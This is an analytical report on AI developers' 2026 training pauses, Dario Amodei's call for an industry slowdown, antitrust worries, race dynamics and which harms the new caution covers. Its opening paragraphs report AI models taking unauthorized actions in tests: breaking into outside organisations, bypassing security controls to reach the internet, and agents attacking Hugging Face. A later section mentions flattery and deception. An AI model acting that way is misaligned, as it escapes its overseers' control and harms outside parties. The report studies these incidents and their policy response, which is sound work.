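Several developers stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks after its models broke into three outside organisations during tests, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because one had bypassed security controls to reach the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI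 halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Earlier in September, before OpenAI halted that rollout, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for this because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

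His competitors quickly agreed, at least in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Governments were less willing. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

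Antitrust law is another obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The claim is unproven, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Companies that agreed to improve their products more slowly could save heavily on computing while customers paid the same price for less, whether or not safety improved. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

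On 30 November, Anthropic went further by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones. For significantly more powerful models, Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, much longer than his company has accepted alone.

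Six weeks is a significant delay if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. But smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the delay is only partial. One commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. The outside evaluators now working at the company may be able to find out whether that is true.

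Anthropic also had a commercial reason for part of the delay. Much of the work is meant to prevent theft of its models, which are its most valuable property and dangerous in the wrong hands. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company had already disclosed a delay for this purpose in the prospectus for its stock market listing. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it compared with its competitors and hurt its revenue.

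Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This doesn't show that the market rewards companies for slowing down, because investors already knew about at least part of the delay. The German investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other likely causes of the rise, including rumours of strong sales and the shares' addition to widely followed stock indices. The rise suggests that a short delay by a leading developer need not frighten investors, but it is little evidence about how they would react to a long delay or to one by a company that is already behind.

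The race model is also consistent with the delay, because a developer that is far enough ahead in the model can give up some of its lead to be safer. A developer that kept a safeguard that put it at a disadvantage, even as a careless rival overtook it, would be harder to reconcile with the model.

### Can a leader pull the others up?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks a careful company can start a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a good practice, it attracts better staff and customers, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. When recruits turn down other companies to join Anthropic, he tells them to explain to those companies which practice attracted them.

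There is some evidence that competition can spread safety practices. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and Altman agreed to outside evaluators almost at once. But these practices require fairly little of a company, and recruits can easily recognise them. A company that copies a framework might still refuse a six-month delay.

The strategy also requires Anthropic to stay near the front, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several well-known safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco offices on the day its shares began trading.

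Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave this argument for staying in the race. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of disaster would then double from 20% to 40%. The logic is sound, but every developer can use it. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong, but all three will race.

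### Competition is not the only cause

Developers have an obvious reason to blame competitors for a decision they wanted to make anyway. The table groups the main changes by the reasons companies or their staff gave.

| Decision | Role of competition | Other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Stated in the clause | None stated |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion | None stated | A stricter test for what to track |
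| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Blamed by people familiar with the process | Automated tests |
| End of Anthropic's pause promise | The company's main reason | Cost, politics and a bad incentive in the old policy |
| Training pauses in summer and September 2026 | Made them more expensive | Security incidents |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Made it more expensive | Higher safety standards and fear of theft |

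The difficulty and expense of safety measures can make a developer less careful even without a rival. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken and said that the highest level of security wasn't currently possible. A monopolist would have had the same difficulty and might also have rushed to earn back its investment. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years.

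Politics can make competition worse. Karnofsky thought strong enough regulation was unlikely, so Anthropic could not count on the law to restrain its competitors. If Congress required every American developer to wait 60 days, none would lose ground to another by waiting, though all might lose some to China.

Beliefs about risk have changed in both directions. Anthropic loosened its policy after deciding that long lists of required safeguards for future models were too rigid, while the incidents of 2026 convinced Amodei that the industry should slow down. Competition was intense throughout, so it can't by itself explain why developers weakened their promises in February and became more cautious in the autumn. The incidents better explain the autumn change, which is consistent with what happened at Uber, where caution came after visible failure.

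A better study would track how long each developer tests its models before release. If testing times shrank whenever a competitor had just released a stronger model, and lengthened again when the pressure eased, competition would be the likely cause. Comparing models of similar capability would help rule out that some needed less testing. Companies have the testing dates but don't publish enough of them for outsiders to do this well.

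### Which harms the new caution covers

Most of the recent caution concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The mandatory tests in Amodei's proposed law would focus on those dangers and on national security, according to UA.News. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, while other concerns fall under its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. In his September essay, Amodei also listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but his three steps address it only indirectly, by giving society more time to adapt.

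Some of the work should help with everyday harms anyway. Flattery and deception are failures of alignment, so the staff Anthropic has moved to alignment may make ordinary chatbots more honest. Better monitoring might catch both an agent that attacks a power grid and one that sends a false tip to the police. A slower release schedule would also give researchers more time to study each model before the next one replaced it.

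Developers have also taken some steps to address everyday harms. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests. The parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company two months earlier, so this may be another case of a developer responding to a harm that people could see and take to court. These tests grade a model's replies, though, and can't show whether someone becomes lonelier over a year of using it.

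Product teams are well placed to handle many of these problems because they know how people use a chatbot, but they also face the most direct pressure to keep users and release on time. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards, but only for the catastrophic risks its policy prioritizes. If OpenAI began following volunteers for a year to measure loneliness or loss of skill, that promise would not require Anthropic to do the same. Customers would have little reason to demand it either, unless somebody published comparable results for both companies' chatbots.
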